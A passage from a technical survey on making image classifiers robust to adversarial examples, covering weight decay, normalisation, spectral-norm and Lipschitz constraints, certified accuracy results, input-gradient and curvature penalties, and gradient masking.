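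In a network with ReLU activations, max(0, z), and no biases or normalisation layers, multiplying every weight by a positive number a multiplies the final scores by a^L, where L is the number of layers. Halving the weights of a four-layer network therefore divides its scores by 16. The predicted labels stay the same, but the probabilities can change substantially. Suppose the network classifies an image correctly and its scores for the two classes differ by 8. It gives the correct class a probability of 99.97%, and the logistic loss is 0.0003. Halving the weights reduces the difference to 0.5, which lowers the probability to 62% and raises the loss to 0.47. As in the linear case, correctly classified images that had almost no influence on training now have a substantial influence.

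The effect of weight decay on a deep network's boundary is harder to predict. A ReLU network is linear within a small region around each input, and each region has its own weights, norm and tilt, so there is no single angle for the penalty to reduce. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) applies the tilting explanation to deep networks and conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt along low-variance directions. If so, adversarial training and weight decay would correct the same fault, but the conjecture does not establish that weight decay can correct it in a deep network.

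Tanay and Griffin trained two copies of LeNet, a small network for recognising digits, using weight decay alone, with coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.1. The second copy had a lower test error, 1.2% against 1.6%, because the first had overfitted. The second was also harder to fool, since making it give a wrong answer with high confidence took larger changes to the image, and these looked more like parts of digits. They compared the attacks on only one example of each digit, so the comparison gives no estimate of robust accuracy. They add that, in their experience, weight decay helps less as models become more non-linear.

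Some evidence suggests that weight decay makes small networks simpler near the data. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) studied how densely the linear regions are packed in a two-layer network trained on part of MNIST. This density fell late in training, and seemed to fall earlier with stronger decay. Robustness to adversarial examples also improved late in training. However, both changes could have another cause, and these results link decay to robustness only indirectly.

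### Decay on top of adversarial training

Galloway and colleagues' test on the CIFAR-10 photographs measures what weight decay adds to adversarial training, rather than the effect of decay alone. They trained a four-layer network with an L2 coefficient of 0.001 and another without decay. Both networks had 50 epochs of ordinary training followed by 200 epochs of adversarial training with PGD at ε = 8/255. Adversarial training normally includes some decay, and *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) gives 0.0005 and 0.0002 as common values.

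For perturbation budgets below 16/255, weight decay usually raised accuracy under PGD by 3 to 6 percentage points, with a maximum of 6.8 at 5/255. Above 16/255 the network without decay did better, but accuracy there was only about 15%. The gain is modest but useful, because decay adds almost no computation.

Galloway and colleagues also compared the small network with decay to a 32-layer network with about 250 times as many parameters, which Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained. The large network was more accurate under L∞ attack up to a budget of about 40/255. When Galloway and colleagues instead swapped 26% of the pixel values at random, the small network was 63.1% accurate, against 31.7% for the large one and 15.4% for a version of the large one without adversarial training.

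This result says little about weight decay. The networks differed in depth, size and training method, and the small network without decay would be the proper comparison. Decay did help it at every level of swapping, but the benefit was greatest when fewer than 20% or between 40% and 90% of the values were swapped. At 26%, most of the gap probably came from something other than decay. Random swapping is also a form of noise, since nobody chooses the pixels to mislead the classifier. Galloway and colleagues tried an attack that does choose them, using the network's gradients, and the advantage nearly vanished:

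| Share of pixel values the attacker may change | Source images | Success against the large network | Success against the small network with decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 28.4% | 26.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 33% | 20% |
| 3% | 10 | 81% | 69% |
| 5% | 10 | 89% | 88% |

The difference of 13 points at the 1% limit comes from only ten images, and with 100 images it shrinks to 1.5 points.

### Why normalisation layers change the effect

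Galloway and colleagues' analysis assumes a network without normalisation, and their small network had none. Most modern image networks do use it. Batch normalisation takes each feature that a layer computes, subtracts its average over a batch of inputs and divides by its standard deviation. If all the weights W of the layer are multiplied by a, the features and their standard deviation are both multiplied by a, so the factor cancels:

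loss(aW) = loss(W) for every a > 0

Shrinking these weights leaves the function and its scores unchanged, except for a slight effect from the small constant that prevents division by zero. Weight decay on these weights therefore does not turn the boundary the way it does in linear classifiers, where smaller scores give well-classified inputs more influence.

Decay still affects training, much as a higher learning rate would, because the gradient grows as the weights shrink. Multiplying the weights W by a factor a multiplies the gradient by 1/a. Halving the weights therefore doubles the size of a gradient step, and since the weight vector is also half as long, the step's relative effect is four times as great.

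How much higher follows from a balance between two effects. Since changing the length of W does not change the loss, the gradient is at right angles to W, and each step of size η makes W slightly longer. Decay makes it shorter by a fraction ηλ. Under plain gradient descent, the length settles where these cancel, and each step then moves the weights by a fraction

√(2ηλ)

of their own length. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, both common settings, this is 1% per step. Making the decay four times as strong doubles it. The same increase in movement would result from a learning rate four times as high, so the two settings largely do the same job.

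Normalisation doesn't remove the older effect completely. The last layer usually has no normalisation after it, and normalisation layers have their own learned multipliers. If the penalty covers these weights, it can still shrink the scores and give well-classified images more influence. But shrinking the many weights in the earlier layers, where the network learns its features, mostly doesn't have this effect.

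Weight decay also affects training, and the effect depends on the type of network. In *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026) measured sharpness, the steepest curvature of the loss as the weights change. Stronger decay slowed the rise in sharpness during training. In convolutional networks it also damped the oscillations that follow, while in fully connected networks it could hold sharpness well below the level at which training normally becomes unstable. These findings concern training rather than attacks, but they are another reason not to assume that decay in a network acts as a fixed penalty with a predictable effect on the boundary.

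### Recent tests on image networks

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) measured how weight decay affects the robustness of ResNet-18, a standard image network with batch normalisation. They varied the coefficient from 0.000001 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and ran two attacks that needed no access to the trained network's internals, each with an L∞ budget of 8/255. The transfer attack found image changes that fooled ten other networks and applied them to the target. The query attack submitted up to 500 altered versions of each image and used the target's output scores to guide its search.

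Weaker weight decay helped against the transfer attack, while stronger decay helped slightly against the query attack. Under the transfer attack, weakening decay raised robust accuracy from almost nothing at the usual settings to about 27% in ensembles of networks trained on the full data. In ensembles whose members each trained on a separate part of the data, it reached 65%, though clean accuracy was then only 77%. Under the query attack, robust accuracy stayed between 36% and 42% for the first kind of ensemble over almost the whole range of decay strengths, and between 32% and 46% for the second.

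Zimmer and Karame attribute both results to smoothness. A network with little regularisation has a more irregular loss surface, so its gradients differ from those of the networks the attacker used to prepare the changes. The irregularity also puts mislabelled images closer to the originals, so an attacker who can query the network finds them more easily. Their explanation also fits the analysis of normalisation, since lowering the learning rate had the same two effects as lowering the decay. Weak decay therefore helps only when the attacker cannot query the target, and it does not move the boundary away from the data.

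Tuning learning rate, weight decay, momentum and batch size together brought a single network to 51% accuracy under the transfer attack and 30% under the query attack. An adversarially trained network reached about 69% and 68%, with only one point less clean accuracy, but needed far more computation, up to 40 hours on a graphics processor per model.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) report worse results for weight decay alone in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*. They also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of decay coefficients and no adversarial training, and found no robustness to their attacks at any coefficient. Zimmer and Karame's networks probably look better because they faced an attack of only 500 queries. Both studies use CIFAR-10's small photographs, so the figures may not carry over to larger images or to text.

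Lunk and colleagues' theory suggests that normalisation is not the only reason for the difference from linear classifiers. They analyse two-layer networks trained with an objective that closely resembles adversarial training:

loss + ε × (average possible change in the score within the budget, divided by ε) + λ × (sum of squared weights)/2

For small budgets, the middle term is approximately the average dual norm of the input gradient. In a linear classifier the gradient is w everywhere, so both added terms penalise the same weights. In a network the two terms can penalise different things. Small weights limit how steep the function can be, but within that limit it can still be steep where the data are.

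They tested this on photographs of frogs and ships with a two-layer network of 4,096 hidden units and no normalisation layers. Training with the middle term gave about as much robustness as adversarial training. Ordinary training gave less, with or without weight decay, although they report only one decay setting for this test.

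## Limiting how much each layer of a network can amplify a change

Weight decay penalises the total size of a layer's weights, but an attacker benefits from how much the layer can amplify a change to its input. The largest possible amplification is the layer's spectral norm. Multiplying the spectral norms of all the layers gives a limit on how far any change can move the network's scores, and a low enough limit proves that no attack within a given budget can succeed. Penalising the norms alone has protected networks little better than weight decay. Training methods that also require the correct class to score well above the others work much better. The best such network is guaranteed to label about 82% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly, though only against very small changes.

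### From one layer to the whole network

A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds biases and applies an activation such as ReLU. If the input changes by δ, the result of the multiplication changes by Wδ, whatever the biases. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a change:

σ(W) = maximum of ‖Wδ‖₂ / ‖δ‖₂ over all δ other than zero

For a matrix with a single row, this is the L2 norm of the weights, as in a linear classifier. ReLU never lengthens a change, because setting negative numbers to zero cannot move two numbers further apart. A change of length r therefore has a length of at most σ(W₁)r after the first layer, at most σ(W₂)σ(W₁)r after the second, and so on. For a network of K layers, the Lipschitz constant L, which is the largest ratio of the change in the scores to the change in the input, satisfies

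L ≤ σ(W₁) × σ(W₂) × … × σ(W_K)

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, calculated limits of this kind for AlexNet, an image classifier. Its eight layers had limits between 2.75 and 11, but the product of these limits is about 790,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. They note that a small product would rule out adversarial examples, but a large one does not prove that they exist. They suggested penalising the limits during training but did not test the idea.

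*Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* (2018) explains that the same reasoning works for L∞ changes if one replaces the spectral norm with the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. This is the dual-norm rule for linear classifiers, applied to each row of each layer. Most of the research uses the L2 norm.

### How the spectral norm differs from weight decay

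A matrix stretches or shrinks a set of perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. L2 weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights (the squared Frobenius norm), which equals the sum of the squared singular values. Suppose one layer has 100 singular values of 1, and another has one of 10 and 99 of zero. Weight decay penalises both by 100. But the first layer never lengthens a change to its input, while the second can make a change in one direction ten times as long and discards everything perpendicular to that direction.

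Strong enough weight decay limits a layer's spectral norm, because the spectral norm is never larger than the Frobenius norm, which decay penalises. But decay shrinks the weights in every direction, including directions that carry useful information and barely amplify changes.

Calculating all the singular values after every training step would be slow, so most methods estimate the largest by power iteration:

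1. Start with a random vector v and scale it to length 1.
2. Multiply it by W. The length of the result is the current estimate of σ(W).
3. Multiply the result by the transpose of W, scale it back to length 1 and repeat.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. If a matrix stretches one direction by a factor of 3 and leaves the other unchanged, and v starts halfway between the two, the first three estimates of the largest stretch are 2.24, 2.98 and 2.9998. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so training can reuse v and run only one round per step.

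The estimates approach the true norm from below. This hardly matters for a penalty, but in a security guarantee an underestimate of L makes the network look safer than it is. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on these methods, therefore recommends procedures that approach the norm from above. It also describes exploitable errors that other researchers found in widely cited certification software. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an L2 budget of 1.58, although the model had adversarial examples within that budget.

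### Turning the limit into a guarantee

A network with several classes computes a score for each and chooses the highest. Let m be the true class's lead over its closest rival. An input change δ moves the vector of scores by at most L‖δ‖₂. If the true class's score falls by a and a rival's rises by b, then

a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖₂)²

The attacker wants a + b to be as large as possible, which happens when the two are equal, and the sum is then √2·L‖δ‖₂. The label therefore cannot change as long as

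‖δ‖₂ < m / (√2·L)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. It is only a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, whereas for a linear classifier this distance can be computed exactly.

For an image with a lead of m = 5 and a network of ten layers, each with a spectral norm of 1.5, the product of the norms is 1.5¹⁰, or about 57.7. The certified radius is therefore 5/(1.414 × 57.7), or about 0.06. With the same lead and a norm of 1 in every layer, the radius would be about 3.5.

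The second figure is optimistic because the lead would shrink too. In a ReLU network without biases, dividing each layer's weights by 1.5 divides all the scores by 57.7. The lead falls from 5 to 0.087, and the certified radius stays at 0.06, just as rescaling a linear classifier leaves its radius unchanged. The radius grows only if training produces a different function that regains some of the lead without raising the norms.

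Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer network gave the correct class a lead of 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to erase it. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 gave a lead of only 0.34, but its certified radius was about 0.24, so an attacker would have to make a change more than three times as large.

A certified label can still be wrong, because the certificate only guarantees that the label stays the same within the certified radius. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and whose certified radius covers the attacker's budget. True robust accuracy, which is accuracy under the worst possible attack within that budget, is at least this high.

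### Penalising the spectral norm

Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, add this penalty to the training loss:

(λ/2) × (σ(W₁)² + … + σ(W_K)²)

The gradient of each layer's term in the spectral penalty affects only the direction that the layer stretches most. In a network trained with weight decay, a few singular values remained much larger than the rest, while the spectral penalty made all the singular values nearly equal. One round of power iteration per layer at each training step was enough to estimate the largest singular value.

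A convolutional layer applies the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Yoshida and Miyato penalised the norm of the matrix formed by those weights. This norm takes less computation than the norm of the whole operation, but can understate it. With 3 by 3 filters, each pixel contributes to up to nine outputs, so the true norm can be up to three times as large.

They aimed to improve accuracy on new data and did not attack the networks. With training batches of 4,096 images, the spectral penalty gave the best test accuracy in all four of their comparisons. One network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, reached 69.7%, compared with 67.1% for weight decay and 63.9% without a penalty. With batches of 64, weight decay did better in two of the four. The penalty is therefore a reasonable way to improve accuracy on new data, but these results are not evidence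 that it makes a network secure against attacks.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, push all the singular values of each hidden layer towards 1, not just the largest. A matrix whose singular values all equal 1 is orthogonal if it is square, and it preserves the length of every change. After each ordinary training step, Parseval training makes a small correction:

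W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This turns a singular value s into (1 + β)s − βs³, which is smaller than s if s is above 1 and larger if s is below 1. Cisse and colleagues used β = 0.0003 on CIFAR, so one correction only reduces a singular value of 2 to 1.9982. Repeating the correction until the matrix was exactly orthogonal would be too slow, so the norms stay close to 1, but this isn't guaranteed. The single correction adds almost no computation in convolutional layers. In large fully connected layers, Cisse and colleagues saved time by applying it to a random 30% of the rows.

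Residual networks need another change because their blocks add the input back to the output, x + f(x). Even if f has a norm of 1, one block can amplify a change by a factor of up to 2, and ten blocks by up to 1,024. Parseval networks instead use a weighted average of x and f(x), which keeps the limit at 1. Ordinary weight decay on the last layer then controls the Lipschitz constant of the whole network.

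Cisse and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM, the one-step attack. They measured the size of a change relative to the image:

| Network | Unaltered images | Change of about 1% of the image's L2 norm | Change of about 2.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with weight decay | 95.6% | 76.6% | 67.2% |
| Parseval | 96.3% | 81.8% | 69.1% |
| Ordinary, with adversarial training | 95.5% | 86.8% | 84.9% |
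| Parseval, with adversarial training | 96.1% | 86.9% | 84.5% |

Parseval training improved accuracy on unaltered images and gained five percentage points under the smaller attack. Adversarial training gained twice as much under the smaller attack and far more under the larger one, where adding the Parseval constraints to it no longer helped. On CIFAR-100, the combination was less accurate under the larger attack than adversarial training alone, at 39.6% against 51.8%. These were one-step attacks, which are a weak test, and Parseval training's advantage over weight decay disappeared under a stronger attack.

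### Requiring a lead in proportion to the norm

Low norms are of little use if the lead shrinks with them. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, therefore build the certificate into the loss. Before calculating the loss, they add

√2·c·L

to the score of every wrong class, where c is the radius the defender wants and L is the current product bound. An image then counts as correctly classified only if its certified radius is at least c. The network cannot meet this requirement by scaling up its scores, because L grows by the same factor.

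This is the deep-network version of putting the norm penalty inside a linear classifier's loss, so images stop influencing training once the correct class's score leads by enough. If c is very large, giving every image the same scores becomes optimal, as it does when the budget in adversarial training is too large.

The extra computation is about the same as adding one image to each training batch. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the method with three others on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, using a 16-layer residual network. The attack was Carlini and Wagner's, with 100 steps and L2 budgets:

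| Training method | Unaltered images | Budget 0.2 | Budget 0.5 | Budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Spectral norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The spectral penalty beat weight decay by about one point at the smallest budget, but otherwise neither it nor Parseval training did any better than weight decay. Lipschitz-margin training lowered clean accuracy by two points and more than doubled accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The attack started only once from each image, so a more thorough one might lower all these figures.

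Tsuzuku and colleagues attribute the difference to their method enlarging the lead and including batch normalisation in the calculation of L. In normalised networks, penalties on the weights alone have the same weakness as weight decay, because the normalisation undoes any shrinking of the weights.

The certified robustness was much weaker than the robustness measured under attack. Half the SVHN test images had a certified radius above 0.029, about a seventh of the perturbation size at which the network still classified 86.9% of images correctly under attack. When Tsuzuku and colleagues changed the architecture and set a target radius of 0.1, the median certified radius rose above 0.08, but clean accuracy fell to 86%.

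### Networks that cannot exceed a norm of 1

Later methods prevent any layer's norm from exceeding 1. The simplest divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, but this can needlessly remove much of the top class's lead in score over the other classes. Suppose one layer scales two directions by 3 and 0.5, and the next scales them by 0.5 and 3. Dividing both layers by 3 gives each a norm of 1, but together they then shrink every change, and every difference between inputs, to a sixth of its length.

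Orthogonal layers avoid this because they shrink nothing. A common way to build one is to let training adjust an unrestricted matrix θ and use

W = exp(θ − θᵀ)

as the weights, where exp is the matrix exponential. The result is orthogonal for every θ. In two dimensions it is simply a rotation, and training chooses the angle. This extra calculation slows training, but for ordinary matrix layers one can store the finished weights, so classifying an image costs no more than usual.

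ReLU activations can also shrink the lead because they discard any change between two negative values, so many of these networks sort pairs of values or take absolute values instead. Attention, the central component of transformers, poses a harder problem because it has no finite Lipschitz constant. It multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input grows. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

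*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) uses neither attention nor convolution. It combines information from neighbouring parts of an image by shifting some features one position sideways, up or down, which preserves length exactly. The optimiser moves from one orthogonal matrix to another, so training needs no penalty or conversion. This way of updating the matrices adds at most five matrix multiplications per update and made it possible to train networks with up to two billion parameters.

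### Current certified results

Hu and colleagues report the highest certified accuracies for networks of this kind as of January 2026. They trained the CIFAR networks partly on images from a generative model. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they trained separate networks for the small and large budgets.

| Data set | Unaltered images | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
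|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% | – |
| ImageNet, small budget | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| ImageNet, large budget | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

Accuracy on CIFAR-10 has improved substantially since 2021, when a leading network of this type had a clean accuracy of 74.6% and a certified accuracy of 61.4% at 36/255. Part of the improvement comes from adding generated images to the training data, which raised the certified accuracy of one 256-million-parameter version of LipNeXt from 73.2% to 79.2%.

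On ImageNet, the gain at the small budget is slight, since a 2025 network with 86 million parameters had already reached 40.7% certified accuracy with the help of generated images. At the large budget, the best earlier result in the comparison was 14.2%.

The comparison also includes a network trained with a penalty on its estimated Lipschitz constant instead of a built-in limit. Trained with generated images, it certified 78.1% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, while six built-in methods at similar network sizes certified between 76.4% and 78.3%. Penalties can therefore compete with strict constraints at this scale. The early penalties probably did poorly on SVHN more because they ignored the lead and the normalisation layers than because they were penalties.

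All the certified budgets are small L2 distances. A change of 36/255 can move one colour value in an image by 36 of its 255 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.65 levels each. Adversarially trained models are usually tested against much larger changes. The standard L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, which permits L2 changes of up to 1.74, twelve times the smallest certified budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports a best CIFAR-10 accuracy of 73.71% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and Brau and colleagues still treat this as the record in October 2026.

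According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the RobustBench leaderboard uses an L∞ budget of 4/255 for ImageNet. For images of 224 by 224 pixels, this allows L2 changes of up to about 6, while the largest certified budget is 1.

Adversarial training is therefore the stronger defence against changes of the size researchers normally test. But its 73.71% could fall if someone finds a better attack, which can't happen to a correctly calculated certified accuracy. Limiting each layer's amplification also makes it possible to certify an image with only one run of the network. Randomised smoothing, the main alternative for large networks, needs thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image and leaves a small probability that the certificate is wrong.

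### Why the guarantees are small

The product bound assumes that the change leaving each layer points in the direction that the next layer stretches most. In the example with stretches of 3 and 0.5, the product of the original norms is 9, but the two layers together never lengthen a change by more than 1.5. Calculating the exact Lipschitz constant would avoid this overestimate, but this is NP-hard, as *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes, so no known method is fast enough for large networks in general.

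Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how loose the product bound is on a small network for handwritten digits. Without regularisation, the bound was about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. The median certified radius was 0.012, although the median size of a successful attack was 0.97. After Lipschitz-margin training, the bound was only 1.4 times the steepest slope they found, and the median certified radius rose to 1.02. The bound is therefore loose for an ordinary network but can be tight if training takes it into account.

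Tight constraints also make the training data harder to fit. Limiting L to 1 does not by itself rule out any way of labelling images, because dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant leaves the labels unchanged. But it is difficult to also achieve a large lead with a network of practical size in which every layer obeys the limit. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that residual ReLU networks of this kind can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1, given enough layers and features. They know of no equivalent proof for functions with several outputs, which most classifiers have.

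In practice these networks underfit. LipNeXt's clean accuracy of 63.6% on CIFAR-100 is well below the 79.7% of the ordinary network that Cisse and colleagues used in 2017. On ImageNet, preparing networks of the same design for the larger budget lowered clean accuracy from 57.0% to 41.0%. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling its depth from 64 to 128 layers hardly changed either figure.

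The drawbacks come partly from limiting the network's sensitivity everywhere, including at inputs that don't resemble any real image. Penalising the slope only around the training data is less restrictive, but it loses the guarantee.

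## Penalising the gradient of the loss with respect to the input

Penalising the input gradient limits the slope of the loss only at the training examples. The penalty approximates adversarial training with small changes to the input, and on ImageNet it has come within five percentage points of adversarial training while using 63% as much computing time. But the loss can be flat at an image and steep a short distance away. Attacks that follow the gradient may then fail even though the network is easy to fool, and several defences got good results for this reason.

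### From the worst change to a penalty

Let ℓ(x) be the loss on input x with its correct label, and ∇ℓ(x) the input gradient. For a small change δ,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

The last term has the same form as w·δ in a linear classifier, so its largest value within a budget ε is ε times a dual norm:

worst loss within the budget ≈ ℓ(x) + ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

Training with a gradient penalty minimises the right-hand side. The penalty is the gradient's L1 norm against an L∞ attacker and its L2 norm against an L2 attacker. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) use this to show that adversarial training that averages the loss on each image and on its FGSM-altered copy is, for small ε, the same as adding (ε/2)‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁ to the ordinary loss.

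In a linear classifier with the logistic loss, the gradient is w multiplied by −y(1 − p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. The penalty is therefore ε(1 − p)‖w‖*. It is 1% of ε‖w‖* for an example with p = 0.99, and nearly all of ε‖w‖* for a badly misclassified one. Like adversarial training, and unlike weight decay, the penalty shrinks as the classifier becomes more confident in the correct class.

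A Jacobian penalty does not weaken in this way. The Jacobian contains the gradient of every class score, and the loss gradient is a combination of these gradients, weighted by the errors in the predicted probabilities. A small Jacobian therefore keeps the loss gradient small whatever those probabilities are. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, show that adding a Jacobian penalty gives an approximate upper bound on the loss under attack, with an L2 penalty for L2 attacks and an L1 penalty for L∞ attacks. *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) adds the penalty in a second phase of training, so a defender can apply it to a network that is already trained.

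### Differentiating through a gradient

Ordinary training runs each batch forwards through the network to get the loss, then backwards to get the gradient for the weights. A gradient penalty also requires calculating how the input gradient changes with the weights, which means differentiating through a gradient calculation. Drucker and LeCun introduced this method in 1991 as "double backpropagation" to improve accuracy on new data.

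Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, count five passes through the network per batch for training with a gradient penalty, two for ordinary training and eight for adversarial training with three-step PGD. They measured 1.85, 0.75 and 2.94 seconds per batch, respectively.

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, avoid the second differentiation. They compute the gradient once, take a short step h in its direction d, and use the rise in the loss:

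‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂² ≈ ((ℓ(x + hd) − ℓ(x)) / h)²

Training treats d as fixed, so it needs only ordinary backpropagation. Training an ImageNet network this way took about 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards, compared with 20 hours without the penalty.

### Early tests

Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, compared double backpropagation with defensive distillation and FGSM adversarial training on three sets of small images of digits and letters. The penalised networks classified FGSM images made to fool other networks well, and generally did better than adversarially trained networks when the perturbations were large. But they seemed vulnerable to images made to fool them directly, which also fooled every other network. An attacker with perfect knowledge would therefore have succeeded more often than the transfer results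 suggest.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compared the methods more directly by training six-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training or PGD training, each at a range of strengths. At a given clean accuracy, the networks were about equally vulnerable to PGD whichever method was used. The average size of the gradient almost completely determined a network's vulnerability, regardless of the training method. However, the attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of the brightness range, about 1.3/255, and the linear approximation is most accurate for small changes.

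L1 and L2 gradient penalties gave nearly the same results after rescaling, because the two norms of the gradient stayed proportional across networks. For linear classifiers, by contrast, the choice of norm can determine which attacks succeed.

Gradients were also larger on test images than on training images, and the gap widened during training. A defender who measures the penalty only on training data will therefore overestimate the protection it gives.

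### Why gradients grow with image size

The initial weights of a network partly explain why the gradients are large. A unit with d inputs usually starts with random weights of around 1/√d, which keeps its output at a similar size however many inputs it has. An L∞ attacker can shift that output by about

ε × d × (1/√d) = ε√d

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues prove that in untrained ReLU networks, the L1 norm of the gradient grows with the square root of the input dimension d, almost regardless of how the layers are arranged. Going from 32 by 32 pixels to 256 by 256 multiplies d by 64, so this norm should grow eightfold.

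To see whether training removes this effect, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels. Clean accuracy stayed the same, but the gradients still grew with √d and the networks became easier to attack. Stronger PGD training reduced the growth and eventually stopped it, at about the point where clean accuracy began to fall.

Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect when they trained linear SVMs on enlarged digits. The results are compatible because SVM training reaches the same boundary from any starting point, whereas a deep network can keep some of its random initial slope in directions the training data do not constrain. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that something like this happens away from the training points.

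### A flat point near a steep slope

The chief objection to gradient penalties is that they measure the slope of the loss at a single point. Suppose an image lies 0.5 from the decision boundary and the score changes by k per unit of distance. The slope of the logistic loss at the image is then k/(1 + e^(k/2)). Multiplying the scores by 20 can raise k from 2 to 40, which reduces the slope from 0.54 to less than one ten-millionth. This nearly eliminates the penalty, but the boundary does not move, so the image is no harder to misclassify.

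Something similar happened to the distilled networks that Ross and Doshi-Velez tested. Distillation divides the scores by a "temperature", 50 in their experiments, during training but not afterwards. The scores are then so large that the computed gradient can round to zero. On two of the three data sets, FGSM often returned the original image unchanged. When they tested the distilled networks on images made to fool other networks, the apparent robustness disappeared.

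Gradient masking makes the gradient useless to the attacker but leaves mislabelled inputs near the original. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on it. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three common causes: steps that have no usable gradient, randomness, and long chains of computation in which gradients vanish or explode. A training penalty can also cause masking by making the loss surface bumpy.

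Finlay and Oberman derive a condition that separates real robustness from masking. For this purpose they define the loss as the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score, so an attack has to raise it to zero. No change of size ε or less can succeed if

(rise needed) − (largest error of the linear approximation within ε) ≥ ε‖∇ℓ(x)‖*

A gradient penalty lowers the right-hand side, but this doesn't help if the rise in loss needed for misclassification shrinks equally fast, or if the approximation error is large. In networks of useful size the error can only be estimated, so the condition is a guide to robustness and can't certify it.

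### Penalising curvature

Curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes, is one source of that error. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximate the loss by a quadratic. If the gradient points in the direction of greatest curvature ν, the smallest successful L2 change r satisfies

‖∇ℓ(x)‖₂ r + ½νr² = rise needed

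When the loss needs to rise by 1, the smallest successful changes are:

| Length of gradient | No curvature | Curvature of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.36 |
| 0.1 | 10.00 | 0.44 |

Cutting the gradient to a tenth of its original size makes the attack ten times as hard on a flat loss surface, but only about 20% harder on the curved one.

Their method, CURE, therefore penalises the change in the gradient over a short step z:

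‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²

They fine-tuned ordinary CIFAR-10 networks with this penalty for 20 epochs and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. Robust accuracy rose from zero to 36.3% in a ResNet-18 and to 41.4% in a wider network, compared with 43.7% and 45.8% for adversarial training. Gradient masking probably explains little of the gain, since 100 PGD steps lowered the wider network's accuracy only to 41.1%, and an attack that used no gradients left it at 44.5%.

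Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, penalise the error of the linear approximation to the loss. They search within the budget for the input change that makes this error largest, then penalise both the error there and the slope of the loss in that direction. The search takes fewer steps than a full attack, and training on ImageNet was five times as fast as adversarial training. The resulting network kept 47% accuracy on 1,000 test images against changes of up to 4/255.

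On CIFAR-10 they compared this penalty with adversarial training, using the same architecture and a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Unaltered images | Weak attack | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1% | 56.8% | 48.8% |
| Local linearity penalty | 86.8% | 54.2% | 51.1% |

The weak attack would have led a defender to choose the less robust network. Adversarial training can itself cause gradient masking if the training attack is too weak. Qin and colleagues measured approximation errors of around 10 when training used one or two PGD steps, and around 0.1 when it used four or more.

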